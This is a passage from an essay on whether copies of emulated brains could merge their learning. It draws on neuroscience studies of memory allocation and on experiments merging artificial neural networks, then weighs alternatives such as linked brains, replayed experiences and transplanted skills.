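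Some synapses will exist in only one of the copies. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain can store information in where it grows new synapses as well as in how strong they are. An operator could treat a missing synapse as one with a weight of zero, so that adding the copies' changes would keep every new synapse from both. But one copy may have pruned a synapse that the other came to rely on.

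The effect of a new synapse also depends on its position along its dendrite (the branch on which a neuron receives signals). Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, photographed dendrites in mice that explored two new places. When the visits were five hours apart, 43% of the synaptic spines that grew after the second visit were close to spines that had grown after the first. The figure was 20% when the visits were seven days apart, and about 32% in mice that stayed in their home cages. Neighbouring synapses can have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. If two copies each grew a cluster on the same stretch of dendrite, a merged brain would have both clusters, and the neuron might respond in a way that neither copy's experience had shaped.

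### Which cells a memory goes to

Neuroscientists call the cells and connections that hold a particular memory its engram. These cells are not selected entirely at random, which may cause problems for copies that have just forked.

*Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* describes one of the first experiments on this, which Han and colleagues did in mice. They used a virus to raise the level of the protein CREB in some neurons of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and then taught the mice to fear a tone. When the mice heard the tone a day later, the neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their neighbours to show a chemical sign of having taken part in the recall.

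Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, tested whether neurons with extra CREB could bring back a fear memory by themselves. They used a virus to add both CREB and a protein that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. After teaching the mice to fear a tone, they switched on the light without playing the tone. The mice froze 43% of the time, compared with 11% for trained mice whose neurons had the light-sensitive protein but no extra CREB, and 4% for untrained mice with both.

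CREB makes neurons more excitable (they fire more readily), so Rogerson and colleagues then tested excitability directly. They used a pulse of light to make some neurons more excitable just before each training session. Activating these neurons later made the mice freeze 16% of the time, against 3% for mice that had not received the pulse. Both groups feared the tone about equally. The pulse had thus influenced where the memory was stored without noticeably changing how well the mice learned.

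The same thing seems to happen without interference. In *Arc expression identifies the lateral amygdala fear memory trace*, about 93% of the amygdala neurons that already carried a marker of recent activity before training were recruited during it, compared with 10% in untrained mice. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* describes similar findings in the hippocampus, where cells that are more excitable just before an animal explores a new place are more likely to come to represent a spot in it.

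At the fork, the same neurons are the most excitable in both copies. If excitability decides where a new memory goes, we can infer that the first things the debugging copy and the negotiating copy learn should go into many of the same cells. The memories of the leap-year bug and the supplier's terms would then compete for those cells as soon as someone tried to merge them.

In a single brain, memories that share neurons become linked. Sehgal and colleagues let mice explore two places and later shocked them in one. If the mice had explored the places five hours apart, the two memories shared many neurons, and the mice also froze in the place where they had not been shocked. Places explored two or seven days apart did not become linked. But mice did link places explored two days apart when the experimenters used light to reactivate the neurons from the first place on the day in between. Reactivating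 a random set of neurons did not have this effect. *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity* reports that people also tend to recall together things that happened close together in time.

So if a merge works at all, thinking about the bug might remind the merged engineer of the supplier. The two memories might not even stay distinct. Sehgal and colleagues note that linked memories in one brain probably stay distinct because they use different synapses within the shared cells. But one brain forms the second memory with the first already in place, whereas each copy would have formed its memory without the other's, so nothing would have kept the two memories on different synapses.

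The overlap would probably be incomplete. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, found that where a memory goes also depends on which incoming connections the experience strengthens. Code on a screen and a supplier's voice arrive through different connections, so they should recruit partly different cells. Excitability may also matter more in some parts of the brain than in others. *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* found that, three hours after learning, the cells in one part of the hippocampus that had taken part were no more excitable than others, though they might have been during learning. *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event* describes another exception. When mice go through the same frightening event again a day later, the amygdala cells that first held the memory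 are no longer needed for it.

The effect should also be brief. In the computer model in *Intrinsic Neural Excitability Biases Allocation and Overlap of Memory Engrams*, memories formed 6 hours apart overlap, but those formed 24 hours apart use separate groups of cells because the raised excitability has faded by then. After a day apart, the two copies will have different excitable cells because of their different recent experiences, so their new memories should overlap little more than by chance.

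A merged brain might also sort out some of the confusion itself. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* reports that mice can link memories days after forming them, when the cells for both memories become active together after learning. A merged engineer might wake from its first night's sleep with the two days better organised, but sleep could equally strengthen the wrong links.

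### How far the missing format explains the problem

Adding weights requires a common format, because A and B would otherwise list different things, but a common format does not ensure that the result will work. In the three-input neuron above, it was clear which weight was which, and merging still failed. Merging three Hopfield networks with exactly the same wiring also failed. The lack of a standard format, which Bostrom blamed, therefore cannot explain these failures.

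The format also becomes less common with time. *Mind uploading and continuity*, a blog post, argues that the changes that form a memory are relative to the state of the network when it learns. The same changes would therefore mean something else in a copy that has since learned other things. One can estimate how quickly this becomes a problem while the changes are still small. Let f be some measure of the engineer's behaviour that depends smoothly on the weights. Then

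f(W0 + A + B) ≈ f(W0) + effect of A + effect of B + interaction

where the interaction is roughly proportional to the size of A times the size of B. If both lists of changes grow steadily, the effect of each grows in proportion to the time since the fork, but the interaction grows with the square of the time. Merging after one hour instead of ten would make the lessons a tenth as large and the interaction a hundredth as large. Ten hourly merges would then build up only about a tenth as much interference as one merge after ten hours. Neurons have thresholds, so behaviour is not really smooth, and this is only a rough guide.

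Over weeks, representational drift would make merging harder by moving the copies' shared memories into different cells. An operator might have both copies recall the same memory, such as an old office, and compare their brain activity to find which cells now serve the same function. But this would not be enough to translate the synaptic weights, because a neuron in one copy may perform parts of the functions of many neurons in the other.

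Combining whole brain regions from the two copies, such as the language areas from the negotiating copy and everything else from the debugging copy, would not avoid the problem either. Sotala and Valpola point out that each area of the cortex has to learn from experience what the signals from other areas mean. Areas taken from different copies might therefore misinterpret each other's signals, and more so the longer the copies had been apart.

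Bostrom's reason is therefore weakest an hour after the fork and grows stronger as the copies diverge. The overlap in where the copies store new memories should be greatest in the first few hours, so that obstacle would weaken over time. Merging early still looks easier on balance because there are few new memories to collide, but there would also be little new learning to combine.

### When the copies disagree

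If someone solved all these problems and could put everything both copies had learned into one brain, memories of events would cause little trouble. The merged engineer would remember two versions of the same Monday, and Moravec's idea of labelling each memory with the body it came from might be enough to keep them apart.

Two useful skills can conflict. The debugging copy has learned to point out every flaw as soon as it sees one, and the negotiating copy has learned to keep its doubts to itself. A merged engineer would need to know when to do which, and neither copy has learned that. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says he thinks there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

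Beliefs are harder to merge. Suppose the engineer was mildly religious at the fork. A year later, one copy has read a lot of philosophy and become an atheist, while the other has become devout. Averaging their weights might produce an agnostic, but it might also produce someone with no settled view, or someone whose view depended on which memories had just come to mind. An operator could decide to keep one copy's belief, but the merged mind would still remember the experiences and arguments that led the other copy to reject it.

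Software developers have a similar problem when two people edit the same line of a program. The tool that combines their work usually stops until someone chooses which version to keep. With two copies of a mind, it is not clear who should choose. The employer has an interest in the answer, and each copy would presumably choose its own belief. It might be best to let the merged engineer think it over with both sets of reasons available, but how it weighed them would depend on how the operator had merged everything else.

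A merge could instead aim for the engineer who would have resulted from living through both years. This is well defined in a Hopfield network, where the order of learning makes no difference, but order matters for people. Someone who read the philosophy first might never have started going to church, and someone who spent a year in the church first might have read the philosophy quite differently. So there are at least two such engineers, and nothing in A or B indicates which is the right one.

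Sotala and Valpola expect conflicts even between minds that think they agree. Two minds might merge because both want to promote communism, and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Merging might also produce new preferences that nobody had predicted. They add that people already live with many contradictory preferences, so a merged mind would not have to be consistent to function. A longer and deeper integration might also reduce the conflicts. But they say nobody knows what kind of merging process would leave a mind sane.

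They also mention Shulman's way to find out. If emulations were willing to take part, researchers could try many ways of merging them, delete the failures and keep whatever worked. This might well solve some of the technical problems. Researchers can check whether a merged engineer still speaks normally, remembers both Mondays and can find a bug, but they have no comparable way to check whether the engineer should believe in God.

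## What the merging of artificial neural networks shows

Nobody can try merging two copies of a brain, but researchers have been merging copies of artificial neural networks for more than a decade. These networks learn in steps. In each step, a program shows the network a batch of examples, measures its error (the "loss") and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Large networks usually get a long general training followed by a short one on a particular subject, called fine-tuning. A generally trained network can therefore stand in for the snapshot, and specialists fine-tuned from it can stand in for the copies. Merging such specialists works better than the arithmetic in the last section might suggest, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the reduction tends to grow with how long they trained apart and how many there are.

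### Why a shared start matters

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train a network on what people type and photograph without collecting it from their phones. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current network to a random selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data.
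3. The server averages the weights that come back, counting phones with more data more heavily.
4. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

One experiment tested whether averaging the weights of two networks could work at all. Each network learned to read handwritten digits from its own 600 images. When the two had started from different random weights, the averaged network was far worse than either. When they had started from the same random weights, it had a lower loss on the full set of images than either original network.

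Averaging also worked when the copies learned different things, but much more slowly. In one test with 100 simulated phones, a network needed 173 rounds of averaging to reach 99% accuracy when most phones held images of only two digits, compared with 18 rounds when every phone had a mixture of all ten.

Networks that start from the same random weights cannot always be merged by averaging. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an untrained network and fully trained both on the same images in different orders. For all but the smallest network, averaging the two sets of weights gave a network that did no better than random guessing. Averaging worked when they trained the network for a while before copying it. Small networks needed 1.5–3% of their training before copying, and larger ones needed 16–20%.

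Copies that fork later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. So Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the small networks and gave the copies a full course of training after the fork, however late it came. They got the same result, so for copies learning the same task, a shared past mattered much more than a short separation. This is encouraging for emulations, since two copies of a forty-year-old engineer share forty years of training. If brains have a similar threshold, the engineer probably passed it in childhood.

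### Merging specialists

Merging is easiest when the copies have all been trained on the same data. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one vision network 72 times on the ImageNet image collection, with different training settings. Averaging the weights of all 72 copies produced a network that classified 79.97% of test images correctly, slightly below the best single copy's 80.38%. They then built an average one copy at a time, starting with the best, and kept each addition only if accuracy on a separate set of images did not fall. This "greedy soup" reached 81.03%. Running all 72 networks and combining their answers reached 81.19%, but took 72 times as much computation to run.

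Copies of an emulation would mostly have learned different things. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned copies of a vision network on eight subjects, including car models, satellite photographs and traffic signs. They subtracted the starting weights from each specialist's weights to get a "task vector", which is the same thing as the lists A and B in the last section. The merged network is

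W0 + λ(A + B + …)

where λ is a number that the researchers choose by trying several values on held-out examples. Setting λ to 1 gives adding, and setting it to one divided by the number of specialists gives averaging. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of their specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so they had little in common to count twice. The largest overlaps were between subjects that all involved reading digits.

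Being able to choose λ helps. For the last section's neuron with three inputs, adding and averaging both got both cases wrong, but setting λ to 2 gives merged weights of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the same as those of the neuron that practised both cases. Nothing in A or B indicates that λ should be 2, so an operator would have to test the merged neuron on both cases to find out.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, a method that tries to remove conflicts before merging. TIES first resets the smallest 80% of each specialist's changes to zero, since specialists do about as well without them. For each weight, it then adds up the increases and the decreases across specialists, picks the direction with the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. The paper compares TIES with other methods on the same eight subjects, using two sizes of network.

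| Average accuracy on eight subjects | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One network trained on everything | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| TIES | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1% | 84.5% |
| Plain average | 65.8% | 79.6% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because its network corresponds to one engineer who lived through all the copies' experience. That network lost almost no accuracy by learning all eight subjects, so it had room for all of them. The merged networks lost accuracy because the specialists had learned separately. TIES also starts by discarding the smallest 80% of changes, and nobody knows whether a brain could lose that share of a day's synaptic changes without harm.

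### Matching neurons first

Networks with different random starts can sometimes still be merged. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because two neurons can swap places, keeping their connections, without changing how the network behaves. Two networks may therefore have learned much the same thing with their neurons in a different order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, comparing either their weights or their responses to the same inputs, and then average the two networks. For wide networks trained on small pictures, the averages were as good as the originals. On ImageNet, matching removed only 67% of the extra loss that averaging caused.

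They also merged networks trained on different mixtures of pictures. One network got 80% of the examples from half the categories and 20% from the other half, and the second network got the reverse. The merged network had a lower loss than either, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the pictures. To merge more than two networks, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes matching and merging them in pairs, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

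Two copies of a brain would not need their neurons reordered at the fork, when every neuron has an exact counterpart. They might need it after weeks of representational drift, but reordering would probably not be enough. In the mouse recordings of Peters and colleagues, drift amounted to a rotation, which blends the roles of many neurons, whereas Git Re-Basin pairs each neuron with exactly one other. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that separately trained networks are also related by such blends, which may be why Git Re-Basin works poorly on narrow networks.

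### Many specialists

The largest study so far gives a rough law for how much each additional specialist contributes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming from each of several language models, which had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested 10,866 merged models in all. On average, the loss after merging k specialists was close to

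floor + A/(k + b)

where b is small and both the floor and A depend on the size of the model. The 1/k arises because averaging k specialists reduces the random part of their differences in that proportion. If b is zero, five specialists give 80% of the improvement that one could get by going from one specialist to infinitely many, and six give 83%. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) likewise finds that the best merging methods stop improving after at most six models.

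If merged emulations followed this law, combining a thousand copies would be only slightly better than combining six. For example, if only one copy has learned a lesson, a plain average of a thousand copies applies that lesson at a thousandth of its strength.

Some merges also do much worse than the average. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight language specialists. In two-thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's score on at least one task, and only one group stayed within 10% on every task. In another test, they averaged eight specialists made from one model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a yes-or-no task about what pronouns refer to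 fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far below what guessing would achieve.

The choice of tasks to combine mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Conflicts between weight changes, which TIES is designed to remove, hardly predicted the failures. Differences in how the specialists represented their inputs internally predicted them better. A merged model has to use a single representation, and Cao and colleagues calculate how much error this can force. If the specialists' representations have d dimensions and lie up to a distance Δ apart, the squared error may have to be as large as Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)), or almost half of Δ² when d is large. An operator might therefore be able to predict a bad merge by showing both copies the same things and comparing their brain activity.

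It is less clear whether size helps. Wang and colleagues found that larger models merge more easily, as did *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which tested models of up to 64 billion weights. It also found that merges of eight large specialists often did better on new tasks than a single model trained on all their tasks. But in the tests of Cao and colleagues, the average loss from plain averaging rose from 13.7% for the smallest version of one model to 19.0% for the largest. Wang and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Cao and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's score the merged model kept. The second measure seems closer to what an employer of merged engineers would care about.

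### Long separations

Frankle's copies could train apart for a long time because they were learning the same thing. Time apart does more harm when copies learn different subjects. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained vision specialists in eight subjects for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged them at each stage. Two merging methods, task arithmetic and TIES, worked best on specialists trained for 256 steps. Continuing to 2,048 steps made the specialists 1.6 percentage points more accurate but the merged network about 3 points less accurate. Language specialists showed the same pattern. Plain averaging did not get worse with longer training, but it usually produced the least accurate merged networks.

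Horoi and colleagues traced the damage from merging to unusual examples. The networks learned typical pictures within about the first hundred training steps, after which the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for over half of the remaining loss. By training 40 networks with different examples left out, they showed that a network could get these hard cases right only by memorising them. Merging destroyed much of what the networks had memorised, and over half of the forgotten examples were among the hardest 30%. Leaving the hard examples out of training made the merged networks worse overall.

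*Will it Merge?* (2026) supports this, finding that what the original model already knew is a key predictor of whether later learning survives a merge. Merging seems to best preserve what a specialist could almost have worked out from the snapshot. By analogy, a merged engineer might keep a general improvement in bargaining but lose the fact that one supplier accepts late delivery in return for a larger deposit. This is an inference from picture classifiers, but if it holds for emulated brains, the loss would be serious, because particular facts are much of what a copy learns in a day.

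Early merges do better for a mathematical reason. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that if each copy makes a single pass through its data and corrects its weights once at the end, the sum of the corrections is exactly the correction one network would have made after seeing all the data. From the second pass on, each copy corrects weights that differ from those of the other copies, so the sum becomes less accurate. The paper also finds that merging fully trained specialists gives no better results than merging them after one pass. But this doesn't hold for every merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that for small language models, the best length of training depends strongly on how they are merged.

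The obvious remedy is to merge often. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) studies a method called DiLoCo, which trains up to eight copies of a language model on different batches of text. Every 30 steps, it averages their changes, updates a central model and restarts all the copies from it. The paper compares this with ordinary training, in which the machines pool their corrections at every step. With eight copies, DiLoCo's final loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model had a slightly lower loss than under ordinary training.

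These copies started from random weights, as did the ones that Frankle and colleagues trained to the end and could not average. The networks and data were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but merging every 30 steps probably explains much of the difference in results. Within a single experiment, McMahan and colleagues found that when copies of a network trained on Shakespeare made very many passes through their own data between averages, progress could stall or even reverse. Long gaps between averages did not harm their digit network.

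All these experiments use data that researchers had prepared. None of them merges what copies of a working AI system learned while doing their jobs, as Bostrom's billion synchronised programs would. McMahan and colleagues came closest, with a simulation that treated over 500,000 people who posted on social media as phone users. Their network took 35 rounds to learn to predict the next word correctly 10.5% of the time, while a version that averaged after every correction needed 820.

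### From artificial networks to brains

A common snapshot would probably make emulations much easier to merge too, and merging them often, before they diverge much, would probably work better than merging them rarely. But there is no way to convert 30 training steps into hours of an engineer's life, so "often" could mean every evening or every few seconds.

Frequent merging would also interrupt work. In DiLoCo, every copy continues from the same merged weights. An emulated engineer merged in the middle of a negotiation would remember several other copies' mornings as well as its own, and would have to work out which one to continue. An operator might avoid this by replacing only each copy's synaptic weights and keeping its current brain activity, but that activity might be incompatible with the new weights.

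Other differences make brains harder to merge. These artificial networks have fixed wiring, so every connection in one copy has a counterpart in the other. Brains grow and prune synapses, so one copy may have synapses that the other lacks. Researchers also know exactly how the artificial networks learn. The argument for merging after one pass depends on each change being a correction computed from a known measure of error, and nobody knows whether a brain's changes have that form.

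Most importantly, researchers can test a merged network with little time and effort. They use held-out examples to choose λ, to build greedy soups and to decide when specialists should stop training. A vision network can classify thousands of pictures in minutes, and each picture has a right answer. But such tests can be too easy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains from many merging methods shrink or disappear when a task requires a combination of abilities that none of the original models had. A merged engineer would need such a combination to judge when to point out a flaw and when to keep quiet.

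### Trying merges on copies

Emulations are software too, so an operator could follow Shulman's suggestion of trying many merges and deleting the failures. Bostrom similarly argues, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints, that it would be easy to add neurons to one area of an emulation's cortex, or make them more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that their proposal for joining minds skips many details that only experiments could settle.

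Trial and error works well when there are few settings to choose. Trying ten values of λ takes ten trials, but if the best value differs between five brain regions, trying every combination takes 100,000. Wortsman and colleagues could avoid such a search by having a training program adjust the mixture layer by layer to reduce the network's errors, which raised accuracy to 81.37%. A whole person has no comparable error score for a program to reduce.

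If each candidate needs a week of tests, 100,000 candidates need about 1,900 years of subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, each week would take ten minutes, and a large clan could perhaps afford the hardware if the settings it found also worked for later merges. They might, since TIES reached 72.4% on the smaller vision network with settings fixed in advance, close to the 73.6% it reached with tuning. If every pair of copies needed its own search, merging would take far more computing than letting one copy spend a few weeks learning what the other knew.

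The ethical problem could be more serious. If emulations have experiences, each candidate is someone, and a failed one might be confused, terrified or in pain. The two original copies could consent to the merge, but the merged engineer could not consent before it existed. Some people would regard deleting a failed candidate as killing. Researchers could reduce the harm by practising on emulated animals and by stopping candidates at the first sign of distress, although they could not learn from an emulated mouse whether a merge had left its beliefs coherent.

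Short tests would be kinder to the candidates that fail, but would miss some faults. A candidate that could not speak would fail within a minute. One that had lost a few memories, as merged networks lose their hardest examples, might pass every test of its engineering, and the loss might go unnoticed for months, until it failed to recognise an old friend.

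## Ways to share learning without merging brains

Copies that cannot merge could still share some of what they learn. An operator might wire their brains together, play one copy's experiences to another, or transplant part of one brain into another. The copies could also teach each other, or the operator could keep the best-trained copy and replace the rest with copies of it. Teaching already works for humans, and replacing copies requires only the ability to copy an emulation. The other methods would probably need a much better understanding of the brain. Most experiments in connecting brains have so far passed little more than yes-or-no signals between them.

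### Wiring brains together

The two hemispheres of a human brain exchange signals through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals). Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and each hemisphere then loses access to much of what the other perceives. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes the usual demonstration. An experimenter shows a word on the patient's left, where only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient, who speaks with the left hemisphere, reports seeing nothing but picks out the matching object with the left hand.

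Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse operation, joining two separate brains until they work like two hemispheres. They guess that this would take about as many connections as the corpus callosum has, or at least millions. The implants they cite, from 2012 and earlier, had at most about a hundred electrodes. Emulations would avoid this hardware problem, since a program could add a connection between two emulated brains much as it would within one.

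A direct link between the copies' brains would not help an employer much. Sotala and Valpola expect two joined brains to share one stream of attention, so the debugging copy and the negotiating copy would become one worker with a very large brain. If the operator later cut the link, neither copy would have access to what the other had stored, except for anything they had passed across while they were joined.

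Sotala and Valpola's way around this is the exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that attaches to a brain and gradually learns to work with it. It could also connect to other people's exocortices. Several streams of thought could run in it at once, each with its own pattern of neural activity, while sharing one set of synaptic weights. When one stream learned something, the shared weights would change, so the other streams could use what it had learned.

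In an emulation, this would mean keeping one list of weights and several lists of current brain activity. Companies already run chatbots similarly, with one set of weights serving many conversations, but those weights normally stay fixed while the chatbots talk. If every stream kept changing the weights, the result would be much like merging the copies at every moment. This is perhaps the most promising form of the idea, because frequent merging worked well in artificial networks. But one brain's synapses would have to store everything all the streams learned. The streams might also get confused, because a brain forms memories of events within seconds. The negotiating stream might remember finding a bug a moment ago and lose track of which job it was doing.

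Sotala and Valpola's evidence that a brain would accept an exocortex is indirect. When surgeons rerouted young animals' visual signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process vision. Adult humans can learn to see crudely through a display that presses patterns onto the tongue. The paper also relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. In this theory, each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas help select one, so that most areas end up representing the same object. An exocortex that followed this rule and had enough connections should be able to take part in this process.

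Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, which may be the closest thing in nature to two copies sharing a day's memories. According to Sotala and Valpola, the hemisphere that slept does not remember what happened while it slept until both have been awake together. But those hemispheres have been connected all their lives. A brain and a new exocortex would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. They leave out some details, including how to keep the streams of thought apart in the exocortex.

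Two recent copies might skip much of this learning. At the fork, each neuron has an exact counterpart in the other copy, so an operator could model the new connections on existing ones inside each brain. The signals would then reach cells already tuned to roughly the same kind of signal. This is speculation, and the extra signals might upset the balance of activity in both brains.

The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan show that two people can share a brain connection without becoming one person. Zohny and Savulescu explain that the twins' brains are joined at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Each twin can report what the other's eyes see and where someone is touching the other. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats certain foods Krista dislikes. The twins also say they talk to each other silently, but nobody seems to have tested this. However, their link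 formed before birth, and most of what they are known to share is sensation and movement rather than the kind of thing a worker learns in a year.

Linked emulations would also have to run close together. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. A signal takes very roughly 10 milliseconds to cross the corpus callosum. To match that at a thousand times human speed, a link could be at most about 3 kilometres long, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light.

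### Reliving another copy's day

Suppose ten copies of the engineer each work an eight-hour day, and each wants to relive what the other nine did. That takes each copy 9 × 8 = 72 hours, or nine more working days. In general, each of N copies spends N − 1 times as long reliving the others' work as it spent doing its own. With a thousand copies, each would need 7,992 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to catch up on a single day.

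Running the copies faster would not make this cheaper, because the hourly cost rises with the speed. At ten times human speed, a copy would finish its 72 hours in just over seven hours of real time. The operator would still pay for 72 hours of thinking, and the copy would still age 72 hours in its own experience.

The copies also cannot catch up by reliving one another's work at weekends. If ten copies keep fully up to date with one another, each spends a tenth of its time on its own work and nine-tenths on everyone else's. Together, they gain no more new experience than one engineer working full time. Skipping the dull parts would help. If only one hour in eight were worth reliving, each copy would need nine hours instead of 72 to catch up on the other nine copies' eight-hour day. But somebody would have to choose those hours, and a beginner might not recognise the important moments.

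The simplest recording would hold only what the copy saw and heard. Hanson expects ems to save such recordings throughout their lives. Another copy could watch one without new brain technology, but only as a spectator. Suppose the debugging copy watches the negotiating copy wait through a supplier's long silence. It sees that waiting worked, but it doesn't have to resist the urge to speak. It also can't find out what would have happened if the negotiating copy had spoken, because nothing the spectator does changes the recording.

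Much learning depends on correcting one's own mistakes. A spectator can get part of this benefit by pausing before each decision and guessing what comes next, as chess players do when they study other people's games. This takes longer than watching. It also works better for judgement than for physical skills, since guessing how a surgeon will move a scalpel gives little practice in moving one.

A fuller recording would include the brain activity itself. In *Mindmelding*, William Hirstein proposes connecting two people's brains so that one can have the other's conscious experience. Sotala, in a *Book review* of *Mindmelding*, imagines audiences replaying recordings of actors' experiences. If each brain took practice to interpret, an audience might stay with a few familiar actors, and copies of one actor would have an advantage because someone who had learned to interpret one copy could interpret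 them all. By the same reasoning, two copies of the engineer should find each other's recordings much easier to interpret than a stranger's.

The strongest form of replay would force every neuron in the debugging copy to fire exactly as its counterpart had in the negotiating copy. The debugging copy's synapses would then probably change much as the negotiating copy's had, since neural activity drives those changes. But this would be close to adding the negotiating copy's weight changes to the debugging copy's, and it could damage what the debugging copy had already learned. A weaker replay would be safer because the debugging copy could react in its own way, but it would learn less of what the negotiating copy had learned.

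### Transplanting skills and thoughts

Sotala describes a population of digital minds that could divide up nearly all their learning. Whenever one mastered a skill, it would package the skill as a self-contained module and give it to the rest. In the most extreme version, which Sotala takes from Bostrom, minds would rely on a small number of modules for all their skills and learn very little themselves.

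An emulation might learn a skill in this form if the operator added a patch of blank cortex to the engineer's brain before the fork. One copy would then learn Spanish with the rest of its brain frozen, so that only the patch could change. The operator would copy the trained patch into the other copy. If that copy's brain had been frozen too, it would still send the patch the same signals and interpret its output in the same way.

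But a frozen brain cannot learn anything else in the meantime. If the operator lets it change, the patch will gradually adapt to a brain that no longer matches the other copy's. Some of the learning would probably end up outside the patch, in areas for hearing and for moving the tongue. Engineers could perhaps test this on artificial networks, but nobody yet knows which human skills would fit in such a patch.

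Transplanting a skill might also transplant some of its owner's preferences. For example, a debugging copy that received the negotiating copy's skill might start keeping quiet about bugs. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds could share memories and skills without sharing desires, but Sotala's review makes this look harder because it attributes some preferences to automatic habits, some to how the brain processes what it perceives, and some to the processes that choose between actions.

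Hanson's more modest proposal is a form of mind-reading. If an operator copied the activity in one area of an em's brain to the matching area of another's, the second em could read the first's surface thoughts. Like speech, this would transfer only a passing thought, but it could include a mental image or a feeling that was hard to put into words. Copying the activity would not change the reader's synaptic weights, so the reader would still have to learn from the thought.

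It should work best between recent copies, whose areas match neuron for neuron. Representational drift could spoil the match within weeks, so older copies might need a regularly updated translation between their activity patterns.

### What experiments have sent between brains

Animal experiments are further from sharing knowledge than they sound. In *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013), Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues linked the brains of pairs of rats in separate boxes. One rat, the encoder, saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever. A computer compared the activity in its motor cortex with an average from earlier trials and turned the difference into electrical pulses in the motor cortex of the second rat, the decoder. The decoder had to choose the same lever without a light to show which one it was.

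Decoders chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 96% for encoders and 50% for guessing. When the experimenters unplugged the stimulation cable, the decoders did no better than chance. Decoders were correct 62% of the time in a similar test, in which the encoder felt with its whiskers whether a gap was wide or narrow. The result was the same when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

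The signal carried at most one bit of useful information, left or right, and the decoders received much less because they were so often wrong. If left and right were equally likely and so were errors in each direction, an accuracy of 64% corresponds to about 0.06 bits per choice. At that rate, it would take about 17 choices to convey one full bit. The decoders had also learned in advance that many pulses meant one lever and a single pulse the other. They did not receive the encoder's knowledge of the task. Cossins reported in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats* (2013) that some scientists doubted such links could lead to an "organic computer" made of many brains.

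Another experiment from the same year dealt more directly with memory. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) used a task in which a rat presses the one lever offered, waits, and must then choose the opposite lever when both appear. The experimenters had trained "donor" rats to cope with long waits. Five "recipient" rats knew the sequence but had never had to wait more than about three seconds.

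A donor rat and a recipient rat worked at the same time in separate boxes, each offered the same lever. Electrodes recorded signals entering one region of the donor's hippocampus, and a mathematical model predicted how that region would fire when the donor was storing the lever's position well. A stimulator then delivered the predicted pattern to the same region in the recipient. After waits of 8, 12 and 16 seconds, recipients did significantly better with the pattern than without it, though still worse than fully trained rats. Scrambling the model or delivering the pattern three seconds late removed the benefit.

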